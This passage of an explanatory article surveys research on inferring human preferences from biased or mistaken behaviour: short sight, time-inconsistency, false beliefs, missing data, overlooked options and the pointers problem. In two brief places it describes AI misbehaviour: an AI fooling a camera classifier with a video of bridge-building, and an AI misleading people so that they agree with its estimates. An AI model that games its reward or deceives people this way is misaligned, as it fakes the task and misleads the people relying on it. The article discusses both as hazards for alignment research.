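| 3 | 0.20 | 0.07 | almost 0 |
| 4 (true) | 0.20 | 0.03 | almost 0 |

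Random mistakes would not have this effect, because independent mistakes cancel out over many walks. If the walker saw both rewards, about 5 walks in 100 would end at the nearby one. The observer can estimate the difference between the rewards by taking the log of the ratio of the two counts. The true difference is 3. If 3 walks happen to end at the nearby reward instead of 5, the estimate is 3.5, and if 7 do, it is 2.6. The typical error is about 0.5 after 100 walks and 0.05 after 10,000.

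The short-sighted walker's counts converge just as reliably, but to a difference of −1, which is 4 below the correct value of 3. More walks reduce the scatter around −1 but don't move the estimate closer to 3.

An observer who knows about the four-step limit avoids this error. To that observer, these walks are evidence about only the nearby reward, so all five values of the distant reward keep their probability of 0.20. To learn more, the observer has to watch the same person start closer to the top.

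### When a known bias helps

Chan and colleagues studied simulated people, because an experimenter can't choose which biases a volunteer has, or look up the volunteer's true reward to check the answer. They produced each bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation, and could vary its strength. Some simulated people overestimated their control over events, or were too optimistic about them. Others were especially averse to losses, or cared about the best moment of an experience instead of its total. Short sight came in several forms, including a low discount factor (gamma) and planning only a fixed number of steps ahead.

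The main tests used 20 randomly generated decision processes, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. An observer watched up to 30 steps at a time and applied Bayes' rule exactly. The score was the log loss, the negative log of the probability the observer ended up giving to the true reward, so lower is better.

When the observer knew the bias and its strength, every type of bias except loss aversion had some setting at which behaviour was more informative about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour. This can happen because a rational person may do the same thing under many different rewards. In another example on the lake, the larger reward is 4 and the smaller is either 1 or 0. A rational walker goes round a hole to reach the 4 in both cases. A walker who plans five steps ahead takes the smaller reward if it is 1, so the observer can work out its value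 only from this walker's path.

Random noise can be informative for the same reason. A perfect chooser always takes the cookie, whether it is worth 1 or 4 more than the apple, but a noisy chooser with a beta of 1 takes it 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1 more and 98 per cent when it is worth 4 more.

The effect also appeared in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge into traffic and the driver had one of four possible rewards. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the observer's log loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 (log 4) it would get by guessing, so it had learned almost nothing. When the driver planned three steps ahead, the loss fell to 0.690, which means the observer typically gave the true reward a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.25. The seven-step driver merged under all four rewards. The three-step driver also merged, unless speed mattered enough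 that it left the road to overtake.

The results were much worse when the observer assumed noisy rationality with a beta of 10, whatever the person's actual bias. This wrong assumption affected the results far more than which bias the person had, and it could leave the observer worse off than with no observations. In the example of the walker on the lake, the observer's probability for the true reward fell from 0.20 to 0.03 after one walk.

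A rough model of the bias was often enough to avoid most of this. Assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength often beat assuming noisy rationality, and so did confusing a low discount factor (gamma) with a fixed number of steps planned ahead. But Chan and colleagues told their observer the type of bias, and they say that learning more from a biased person than from a rational one takes a precise model. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, though this would presumably be unsafe on a real motorway.

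### Giving in at the doughnut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to infer a person's biases and preferences together. Their main example is hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward d steps away by 1 / (1 + kd) instead of gamma to the power d. The constant k sets how impatient the person is.

With k at 1 per day, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only 110 / 2 = $55 today. But $110 in 31 days (worth 110 / 32 = $3.44 today) beats $100 in 30 days (100 / 31 = $3.23). When day 30 comes, the person changes their mind and takes the $100. That can't happen with an ordinary discount factor, because each day of delay multiplies the value by the same gamma. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, point out that discounting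 by powers of gamma is the only kind that never causes such reversals.

Evans and colleagues imagine someone walking to a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop. Suppose the shop is three steps away and the café five. A doughnut gives 4 at once and −2 a step later, and the café's lunch gives 1 at once and 4 a step later. With k at 1, the values are:

| Where the person is | Doughnut | Café |
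|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4/4 − 2/5 = 0.60 | 1/6 + 4/7 = 0.74 |
| One step from the shop | 4/2 − 2/3 = 1.33 | 1/4 + 4/5 = 1.05 |

The person sets off for the café and ends up eating a doughnut. Evans and colleagues call someone who fails to foresee this naive, and someone who predicts the temptation and takes another route sophisticated. If that route is one step longer and avoids the shop, the café is worth 1/7 + 4/8 = 0.64 when judged from the start, still more than the doughnut.

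Their program considers possible people who differ in how much they like each place, how noisily they choose, how strongly they discount, and whether they are naive or sophisticated. It can also include people with false beliefs about which places are open. It uses Bayes' rule to infer which of these people probably took the observed path. A walk that heads for the café and ends at the doughnut shop suggests either a very noisy person or a naive one. If the person is naive, they must prefer the café, or they wouldn't have headed for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts.

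In a test with three outings, the person ate doughnuts twice and once took the long way round to the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the long walk as noise. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and this rose further when people whose choices were very noisy were ruled out.

Evans and colleagues then showed the same three outings to 50 people, of whom 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so the true split could be even. This result is stronger evidence against counting visits, which would favour doughnuts, than for the program's exact answer. In another experiment, 120 people saw two earlier trips to the café, then rated explanations for a single walk, and they rated temptation highest. When people saw no earlier trips and wrote their own explanations,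 they suggested temptation less often than that the person liked one doughnut shop better than the other or didn't know what was open. The program also ranked those explanations above time inconsistency.

These experiments test whether the program's inferences about others match people's, not whether those inferences are correct. Evans and colleagues themselves want a better standard than human guesses.

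### Knowing the bias may not be enough

Skalse and Abate prove that even if we know exactly how someone discounts, we can't, in general, infer enough about their reward to find the best policy. In their example of a preference reversal, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefit is worth 30. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 beforehand, so the person joins. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

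Now consider a second person, who enjoys signing up for things, which is worth 1. The exercise itself is worth 0 to them but leaves them with an injury worth −2. They plan to go straight home after joining, so joining is worth 1 to them as well. Once they have joined, exercising is worth 0 − 2/2 = −1. If both people are naive and choose by the softmax rule with beta at 1, each joins 73 per cent of the time and then exercises 27 per cent of the time. Their records are the same, but the first would gain 13 in total by joining and exercising and the second would lose 1, so a robot that offers them a lift to the gym helps the first and harms the second.

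This doubt does not arise for someone who discounts the future in the ordinary way, because the rewards that fit their behaviour differ only by reward shaping, which does not change the best policy.

It is also unclear what "best" means when someone's preferences change with time. A person may want to exercise when they are at the gym's front desk but want to go home once they are in the changing room. Evans and colleagues in effect favour the earlier preference by treating the undiscounted rewards as what the person really prefers. That seems right for their example of a smoker who wants to quit and regrets every cigarette, but less obviously right for someone who eats a doughnut on the way to lunch and has no regrets.

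### How accurate the human model must be

Nobody has a perfect model of how people choose, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging result about this.

A small bias in how a person chooses can cause a large error in what an observer infers they want. Suppose a person sets a dial anywhere from 0 to 1, and their preference depends on an unknown number θ, with values near 0 meaning they like low settings and values near 1 meaning they like high ones. The person chooses just as the observer's model predicts, except that when θ is below 0.001, they are a billion times likelier than predicted to choose a setting in a small window around 0.7. If the window is narrow enough, the total probability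 inside it is still tiny, so the model is almost perfect overall. But an observer who sees a setting of 0.7 and relies on the model will infer that θ is near 1, when the person's actual habits suggest it is near 0.

Hong and colleagues show that if actions vary continuously, such a bias exists for any set of observations. It makes the squared error in the inferred reward more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. They think this is unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the actions that the observer happens to see.

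For the encouraging result, they measure the error in the human model by its KL divergence from the person's true behaviour. This is the average log of the ratio between the true probability of an action and the probability that the model gives it. Under certain assumptions,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence

Halving the error in the model therefore halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. The constant c comes from the main assumption, strong log-concavity, which limits how choices can respond to the reward. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. The log-probabilities must also curve by at least c as the reward changes. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward fits the data best.

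The walker who sees four steps ahead doesn't meet these conditions. From the bottom of the lake, the walker behaves the same whether the distant reward is 0 or 4, so the log-probabilities don't curve. The theorem covers milder short sight, such as a gamma that is too low, as long as the other conditions hold. Hong and colleagues also bound the model's error in that case, but the bound can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed gamma of 0.99 and a true gamma of 0.9, the bound is a KL divergence of 720. A divergence of 3 would mean that the model's probabilities were typically wrong by a factor of 20.

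Their experiments were more encouraging than these limits. In three gridworlds, a simulated person could stop at a reward of 1 or continue past lava to a larger one. The person was short-sighted in some tests and overconfident about staying on course in others. Small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. The same was true in *Lunar Lander*, a game where players land a spacecraft on a pad, when the simulated players misjudged the engines or had not finished learning to play.

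Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people playing the game. The reward parameter to be inferred was the position of the landing pad, which the researchers knew, so they could check the answer. Players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Inference using a model of near-perfect play produced a large error in the pad's position. The error shrank steadily as the researchers replaced more of that model with a copy of the players' actual behaviour.

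That is good evidence that a small flaw in the model doesn't necessarily ruin the inference. But the models improved by moving directly towards the right answer, and researchers can't arrange that unless they already have a copy of someone's behaviour.

### Which errors are harmless

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, with unlimited data, an observer who assumes noisy rationality is guaranteed to find the best policies if, in every state, the person tries every action sometimes and takes the best ones most often. It also shows that, among people who try every action, the guarantee holds only if they take the best ones most often in every state. Someone who takes their favourite of three snacks half the time, their least favourite 30 per cent of the time and the remaining one 20 per cent of the time meets this condition. The observer identifies the favourite correctly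 but ranks the other two in the wrong order.

The observer can assume the wrong beta and still be guaranteed to rank all policies correctly, but any other error removes that guarantee. An observer who assumes that people always act optimally has the guarantee only if that assumption is exactly right. The short-sighted walker fails even the weaker condition, because they usually go to the nearby reward when the distant one is better.

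Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace this pass-or-fail test with a measure of how wrong the inferred reward is. They conclude that very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the reward. They also object to how Hong and colleagues measure distance between rewards. Suppose an apple is worth 0. By that measure, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for a cookie are very close, but a robot would fetch the cookie under the first and the apple under the second. Rewards of 1 and 1,000 for the cookie are far apart but lead to the same choice. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero only when two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

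Skalse and Abate add that more than one reward usually ties for the best fit to the data, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish how often strong log-concavity holds. Both criticisms seem fair, but the two groups disagree less about the mathematics than about which cases to expect. Hong and colleagues accept that the worst case is bad, and Skalse and Abate don't claim that typical errors are as large as the worst ones. If a particular person's bias hides part of the reward from view, as on the lake, we can't expect a slightly better model to give a slightly better answer.

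### People who are still learning

Some biases fade with experience. A person choosing films may try several genres before finding out that they like thrillers, and their early choices reflect curiosity more than taste. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from the choices of someone who is still learning what they like.

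The first result assumes only that the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that their average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Regret is the reward the person would have earned by always taking the best action, minus what they did earn. The observer can then find the best action by guessing that it is whatever the person did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, someone who followed these guesses would lose at most 1 more than the learner in total. In a task with many states, the observer remembers the last action in each state, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

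The observer can't recover the rest of the reward from that assumption. Suppose the person picks thrillers from the first day and never tries anything else. They have no regret whether they enjoy only thrillers or enjoy every genre equally. No method can distinguish these cases, so any method will be wrong about at least one of them, however long it observes. The observer therefore can't know what to suggest if the thrillers run out.

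Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a better result for a learner who chooses by the softmax rule and whose estimates of the rewards approach the truth. This learner still chooses less attractive options occasionally, and more often the more they like them, so the observer can estimate the rewards from the log of the observed frequencies, as in the walker example. Suppose human24 is new to the kitchen and chooses at random between cookies and apples for the first ten days, then takes cookies 88 per cent of the time. The estimated difference in reward between a cookie and an apple is about 1.67 after 100 days and 1.96 after 1,000 days, close to the true 2. The estimate improves because the early mistakes make up less and less of the record, which doesn't happen with the short-sighted walker's mistakes.

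This learner eventually knows the true reward of every action, which is a generous assumption. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption doesn't hold for people with limited reasoning ability, and leave such learners for later work.

### Foresight that varies with the situation

A short-sighted person may look further ahead at some times than at others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, extend adversarial IRL to allow for this. They train several policies on one shared reward. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for later rewards. A separate program then learns which mixture of these policies best predicts people's actions in each state.

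They tested the method on recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway. In episodes kept back for testing, its most likely action matched the person's 64.7 per cent of the time on the crossing and 71.8 per cent on the motorway. Ordinary adversarial IRL scored 54.9 and 62.9 per cent. Varying the mixture from state to state also worked better than fixing it for a whole episode. However, a program that only copied people's actions did better than the new method, at 68.9 and 79.4 per cent.

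The inferred reward changed much less than the predictions did. Its correlation with the reward from ordinary adversarial IRL was about 0.75 on the crossing and 0.86 on the motorway, not far from the correlation between two runs of the same method. In all ten types of crossing situation that Kim and colleagues compared, both methods learned a reward that favoured stepping forward over waiting, although people waited more often in six of them. That could mean people wanted to get across and waited only because of the cars. But the researchers had no independent record of what the participants wanted, so better predictions don't show that either reward was right.

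The mixture also may not measure foresight. People whose inferred foresight varied less tended to report more anxiety, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for task performance. The estimated change in foresight near another car on the motorway was only weakly reproducible when they retrained the program. Kim and colleagues propose putting people under time pressure to see whether their inferred foresight gets shorter, as it should.

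### Imperfect demonstrators without a model of their mistakes

An observer can also assume a limit on how badly people do without specifying what kind of mistakes they make. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy. The method keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

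The walker on the lake loses 3 on 73 per cent of walks, or about 2.2 on average. If we set the limit at 2.2 and know, as before, that the nearby reward is 1 and the distant one is between 0 and 4, every value in that range remains possible. We learn nothing about the distant reward, but we avoid the confident mistake in the table.

Suppose a second short-sighted walker starts near the top and sees only the reward of 4. With beta at 1, they go to it 98 per cent of the time and lose about 0.05 on average. If we set their limit at 0.1, the distant reward must be at least 0.9, because otherwise they would lose too much by going there. Neither walker sees the whole lake, but the second walker's behaviour rules out the value that the mistaken observer was almost certain of.

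Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of possible rewards, as long as the limits are correct. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can shrink to rewards under which the truly best policy is optimal, even if nobody demonstrates anything close to that policy. This requires demonstrators who make sufficiently varied mistakes, and limits tight enough to rule out the wrong rewards. The researchers also construct cases in which maximum-entropy IRL and a method based on ranking the demonstrators keep making a sizeable error, while their own method makes almost none. Their experiments with a gridworld and with fine-tuning language models agree with the theory.

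The limits are hard to set. If we assume that the first walker loses at most 0.5, the distant reward can be at most 0.7 more than the nearby one, and the method rules out the true value of 4. To set the limit correctly, we need to know how much the walker loses, which depends on the reward we are trying to find.

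## When the person's picture of the world differs from the robot's

A person can plan perfectly and still act oddly if they are wrong about the world. IRL usually rules this out by assuming that the person and the robot have the same world model.

Suppose human24 can either walk to the cookie jar or take an apple, which is worth 0. Somebody ate the last cookie overnight, so human24 walks to the jar, lifts the lid, finds nothing and leaves. The robot already knew the jar was empty from a sensor inside it. It considers three possible rewards, each giving 2 to one thing and 0 to everything else. With beta at 1, the probability that human24 walks to the jar depends on whether the calculation uses human24's belief about the jar or the robot's.

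| What is worth 2 | If human24 knew the jar was empty | If human24 thought the jar was full |
|---|---|---|
| Having a cookie | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Finding the jar empty | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| The walk itself | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Suppose the same thing happens on five mornings, and each time human24 expects somebody to have refilled the jar. If the three rewards start out equally likely, a robot that uses its own picture gives a probability of 0.03 to human24 wanting a cookie. It splits the rest evenly between a liking for empty jars and a liking for the walk, so it might start emptying the jar at night to please human24. A robot that uses human24's picture gives 0.49 to wanting a cookie, 0.49 to the walk and 0.03 to empty jars. Mornings with a full jar will help it tell whether human24 wants a cookie or likes the walk, because someone who wants a cookie takes one 88 per cent of the time, and someone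 who came for the walk takes one 50 per cent of the time.

### Inferring wants and beliefs together

The robot doesn't normally know what human24 believes, so it has to infer that as well. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for inferring a person's goal g and beliefs b together. If the observer can see the true states s, it reduces to

P(g, b | actions) ∝ P(g) × P(b₀ | s₀) × Π P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g) × P(bₜ | sₜ)

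The first factor is the prior probability of the goal, and the second is the probability of the person's initial belief given the true initial state. Each later step contributes the probability of the action given the person's current belief and goal, and the probability of their next belief given the new state. The paper's own calculations assume that the person knows the environment perfectly, so the belief b always equals the state s.

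Without that assumption, the answer can depend heavily on the robot's initial assumptions about the person's beliefs. In a version without the walk, where human24 believes the same thing about the jar every morning, the robot might begin 90 per cent sure that human24 thinks the jar is full. One trip then raises the probability that human24 wants a cookie from 0.5 to 0.61, and further trips bring it close to 0.9 but never above. If the robot begins with no idea whether human24 thinks the jar is full, the probability stays at 0.5. The robot becomes certain that human24 either wants a cookie and thinks the jar is full, or likes empty jars and thinks it is empty, but no number of trips shows which.

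Rawat and Rust make the general point by counting unknowns. In a kitchen with five states and two actions in each, the policy provides five numbers, too few to determine the reward's 10. The person's beliefs about where actions lead add 40 more unknowns, because each of the 10 state-action pairs needs four probabilities, and the fifth follows because the five sum to one. The discount factor, gamma, adds one more.

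Economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This assumption led to the inference that human24 loves empty jars. The alternative is to fix the reward and infer the beliefs, which works when we have good reason to think we know what the person wants.

In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) studied whether elite professional tennis players serve to the receiver's left, right or body. They calculated each server's best strategy and found that most could win significantly more often by using it. Rawat and Rust explain that the researchers could estimate what servers believe about their chances because the reward is reasonably clear, at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The researchers also had to restrict the form those beliefs could take.

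Suppose a server chooses only between left and right, serves left 73 per cent of the time, and has a beta of 10. The log of 0.73 / 0.27 is about 1, so the server must believe that serving left raises the chance of winning the game by 1 / 10 = 0.1. If match records show that it lowers the chance by 0.02, the server is mistaken. An observer who assumed the server's beliefs were correct would conclude that serving left is worth 0.12 to the server for its own sake.

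### Players who misjudge the controls

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) watch a person do tasks with known rewards and estimate what the person thinks their actions do. They then use those estimated beliefs to help infer what the person wants in a new task, where the reward is unknown.

A program normally learns what actions do from records of a state, an action and the state that followed. A person's false beliefs leave no such record, because the state the person expected never occurred. Reddy and colleagues use the soft Bellman equation and the softmax rule to calculate how probable each action would be under any set of beliefs, then search for the beliefs that make the observed actions most probable.

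One task isn't enough to infer what someone believes the buttons do. If they are trying to reach a target, their behaviour fits the belief that whatever they press takes them straight there. Having them aim for several targets helps to rule this out, because the same beliefs have to explain what they press each time. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the search to beliefs in which each button has the real effect of either that button or another one. This helped when the simulated person had mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere.

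In one test, a simulated person moved around a seven-by-seven grid with mistaken beliefs about what the buttons did, so pressing "left" might move them down. Maximum causal entropy IRL failed to learn the person's reward when it assumed that they knew what the buttons did, but succeeded when it used the beliefs that the program had learned first. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

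Reddy and colleagues also asked 12 people to play *Lunar Lander*, the game that Hong and colleagues later used. The program compared 100 random settings of the game's physics and found that the players' actions made most sense in a slower game. For each button press, it then worked out where the press would have taken the player in the slower game and chose the action that came closest to that result in the real one. With this help, the players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

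This shows that the estimated beliefs were useful, but not that the players held them. A slower game would also help someone who understands the physics but reacts slowly. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may also know how the game works but plan with a simplified version because the real one is too hard to think through. The reason for a player's difficulty hardly matters for helping them land, but explaining the true physics would help only a player who had it wrong. The experiment with people also didn't test whether the program could infer an unknown reward, because the landing site was already known.

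### What the doctor saw and the record lacks

The robot in the kitchen knew something that human24 didn't, but in hospital data the person acting often knows more than the observer. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) imagine doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of the total, and treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset omits blood pressure, IRL infers that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. With beta at 1, the inferred reward for B is log(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.1 higher than for A for every patient. A machine that acted on this reward would give B to everyone, including the patients who need A.

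The blood pressure is like the economists' unseen term, except that it can affect a patient's treatment throughout their hospital stay. Benac and colleagues look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctors' actions look optimal, and measure its size through the reward. They don't try to recover the blood pressure itself.

The program first uses ordinary IRL to fit one reward to all the patients. It then keeps that reward fixed and adds separate bonuses and penalties for each patient, which make particular treatments more or less attractive when the recorded measurements are in a particular range. It chooses these adjustments to make the doctors' actions as probable as possible while keeping the adjustments few and small. An adjustment counts once per patient, however many decisions it affects. The total adjustment per patient, averaged over all patients,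 is the estimate of how much information may be missing.

Benac and colleagues tested this on simulated navigation, a simulator of chemotherapy decisions for brain tumours, and real intensive care records of patients with low blood pressure. In the navigation tasks, the expert had instructions to go left or right, which the observer couldn't see. Accuracy is the percentage of the expert's actions that the model matched. For the navigation tasks, it counts only the places where the instructions mattered.

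| Task | What the observer saw | Accuracy of ordinary IRL | Accuracy with adjustments | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | Position only | 67.9 | 99.6 | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two turns, one instruction | Position only | 59.6 | 98.4 | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two turns, two instructions | Position only | 59.4 | 97.1 | 2.7 |
| Chemotherapy | All but one weak predictor | 93.7 | 97.7 | 0.54 |
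| Chemotherapy | Two tissue measures and time | 91.7 | 97.2 | 0.91 |
| Chemotherapy | Time only | 87.9 | 96.3 | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded measurements | 63.2 | 89.4 | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2 | 90.7 | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8 | 90.2 | 13.66 |

The size of the adjustment changes as it should. A second hidden instruction roughly doubles it, but a second turn governed by the same instruction doesn't. In intensive care, adding measurements that carry little information about treatment barely changes the adjustment, while adding informative ones more than halves it.

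The rise in accuracy isn't evidence that the model could predict a new patient's treatment, because the program chooses each patient's adjustments after seeing how the doctors treated that patient. The 5.63 that remains when the observer has all the recorded measurements could reflect things that doctors noticed at the bedside, as Benac and colleagues suggest, but it could also reflect tired doctors making mistakes or two doctors disagreeing. The method assumes that doctors are near-optimal, so it attributes all of these to missing information.

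### Options nobody noticed

Sometimes the person and the robot agree about every fact, but the person overlooks an option. Freedman, Shah and Dragan's *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they haven't noticed the cheaper, larger pack nearby. If the robot assumes the shopper saw both packs, it infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

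The error comes from including the unseen pack in the softmax. Suppose the robot considers two equally likely hypotheses, one in which the flashy pack is worth 2 and the plain one 0, and one with the values reversed. If it assumes the shopper saw both packs, one purchase of the flashy pack raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.88. If it correctly assumes the shopper saw only the flashy pack, the purchase has a probability of 1 under either hypothesis, so the probability of the first hypothesis stays at 0.5.

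Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated routes across four grids containing lava. In each test, the person chose from one list of routes, but the robot assumed the person was choosing from a different list. Regret is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's actual list. A negative number means the mistake helped.

| Was the best route on the person's list? | The robot's list compared with the person's | Average regret |
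|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some routes missing | 0.04 |
| Yes | Extra routes | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing and some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Extra routes | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing and some extra | 2.06 |

The first two averages cancel because, if the person would choose the same route from either of two lists, mistaking the first list for the second raises regret by exactly as much as the opposite mistake lowers it. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is therefore zero if the two mistakes are equally common. Individual mistakes can still be harmful, and they may not cancel if the robot always errs in one direction.

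The last row is much worse because the person may have picked the least bad of several terrible routes. In one example, the person had two poor routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list left out the rejected route and included others that were shorter and had less lava than the chosen one. So the robot concluded that the person wanted to spend as long as possible in as much lava as possible, which is the opposite of the truth. The worst-case regret in these tests was 24.7.

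Mistakes of this sort can arise naturally. In a further test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might because "goal" suggests an end, so they never considered a route that avoided the lava altogether but didn't reach the goal. The robot assumed that they had considered it and rejected it, and the regret was 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options, since the robot's list is then more likely to include the bad ones that the person rejected. That would prevent some of the worst errors, but it wouldn't help with the peanuts, where the robot assumed one option too many. The robot might do better to ask whether the shopper had seen the other pack.

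### What "cookie" refers to

In the examples so far, the person and the robot could have discussed their disagreements, because both had the idea of a jar, a button or a pack of peanuts. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, considers what happens when they don't share their ideas. He argues that people value things in their own model of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. We infer these things from what we see and hear rather than observing them directly, so in statistical terms they are latent variables.

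In Wentworth's simplified picture, a person chooses the action with the highest expected value of u(X), where X stands for the latent variables in the person's model of the world and u is how much the person values them. The probabilities used to calculate that expected value come from the same model. A robot meant to help the person has to work out u. If it adopts the person's model, it also adopts the person's mistakes, but a better model of its own may lack the variables that u takes as inputs.

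Suppose the robot's model of the kitchen contains amounts of flour, fat and sugar, baking times and temperatures, but no category of cookies. Wentworth thinks some words can still be matched to things in the world. Trees form a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tells us about others, so even an alien with a very different model could find the pattern useful. The things in human24's jar probably form such a pattern too. "Cookie" would then refer to anything that fits the pattern, and the robot could learn to recognise cookies without first dividing up food the way human24 does. But if the jar has only ever held chocolate chip cookies, the robot can't tell from human24's visits to it whether a soft oat bar counts as a cookie.

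Other words may refer to nothing, as in Wentworth's example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, points out that this needn't cause trouble if the person's beliefs already determine what they would want on learning that ghosts don't exist. It is harder when a person's whole morality rests on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors and they wouldn't trust their own first reaction to the news. They might keep their values and drop the explanation, drop everything they had justified by ghosts, or try to work out which values they would have come to hold anyway. Demski thinks they would need philosophical help to choose, so a robot shouldn't simply predict their first reaction and act on it.

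A commenter on Demski's post doubts that this matters much in practice, because most people have few values that depend on any one such belief. Someone who stops believing in ghosts will still want to protect their family. A reviewer of Wentworth's essay argues more generally that people learn, so their present model is better seen as a starting point than as fixed. Human24 still wants a cookie after discovering that the jar is empty. On this view, the robot must infer values that apply to every picture of the world human24 might come to accept, which is hard to do from a few trips across the kitchen.

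Demski's own example is depression. We talk about it as one underlying condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI's model might include all the links between these problems but no separate concept of depression. If people ask this AI to get rid of depression, it shouldn't just convince them that depression has gone. It also shouldn't limit itself to their cruder model, because then it couldn't use its own more detailed one.

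Wentworth suggests looking for the best translation between the two models. Demski replies that there may be no good translation, and proposes testing whether people have reason to believe that the AI's estimate of depression closely follows the truth, even where it differs from their own. We already trust experts in this way, as when we accept a pastry chef's judgement about what counts as shortbread. Requiring the AI to agree with people's estimates would be a mistake, because it could meet that requirement by misleading them.

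### Wanting a cookie and wanting to believe in one

The same distinction applies on the five mornings when the jar is empty but human24 comes downstairs believing there are cookies. If human24 wants a cookie, the robot should refill the jar. If human24 wants only to believe that there are cookies in the house, the robot doesn't need to do anything until somebody lifts the lid, and locking the kitchen would preserve the belief as well as refilling the jar would.

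Both wants can produce the same trips to the kitchen, because people can act only on what they believe at the time. Wentworth concludes that much of what a person values can't be inferred from their behaviour, even if they are perfectly rational. For example, their behaviour doesn't show how much they care about strangers whose lives they can't affect. Showing people pictures of possible worlds and asking which they prefer doesn't help either. If the pictures of one world leave out a genocide, people may rank that world highly, and the AI may infer that they prefer genocides to stay out of the news.

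A question that specifies both what happens and what the person will believe can better distinguish wanting an outcome from wanting to believe it happened. Suppose human24 posts cookies to a friend abroad and is asked to choose between two outcomes. In the first, the parcel arrives but human24 thinks it was lost. In the second, it is lost but human24 thinks it arrived. Human24 prefers the first outcome with probability 0.88 if only the parcel's arrival is worth 2, and with probability 0.12 if only the belief that it arrived is worth 2.

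The robot's own beliefs can cause the same confusion. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski (2018) imagines teaching an AI to build bridges by training a classifier to recognise bridge-building through a camera. The AI can then satisfy the classifier by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. Demski's first remedy is to apply the classifier to the AI's model of what is physically happening, which distinguishes a video of bridge-building from the real thing. With this remedy, a kitchen robot would no longer count a photograph of cookies taped over its camera as a full jar.

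But this leaves another interpretation that fits the training examples at least as well as the intended one. "Cookie" could mean "something that human24 labelled as a cookie during training". Extra examples can't rule this out, because human24 has to label those too. Demski suggests asking people about imaginary cases, including worlds in which nobody is labelling anything. Human24 could say that a kitchen on an uninhabited island still has cookies in it. For that to work, the robot has to describe the island in terms that human24 understands, which is hard if its own model has no cookies.

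## Opposite goals behind the same actions: the limits of behaviour as evidence

The walker on the lake was short-sighted and the shopper overlooked a pack of peanuts, but both were trying to get what they wanted. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what behaviour can reveal if we don't assume even that.

Suppose a person takes a cookie every day without exception. Three different explanations predict this behaviour. The most obvious is that the person loves cookies and acts rationally. But they might also hate cookies and always do whatever they want least, or have no preferences at all and simply take cookies. A helpful robot would bring cookies to the person who loves them and hide the jar from the person who hates them, while nothing it did would matter to the person with no preferences.

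### Every reward fits every policy

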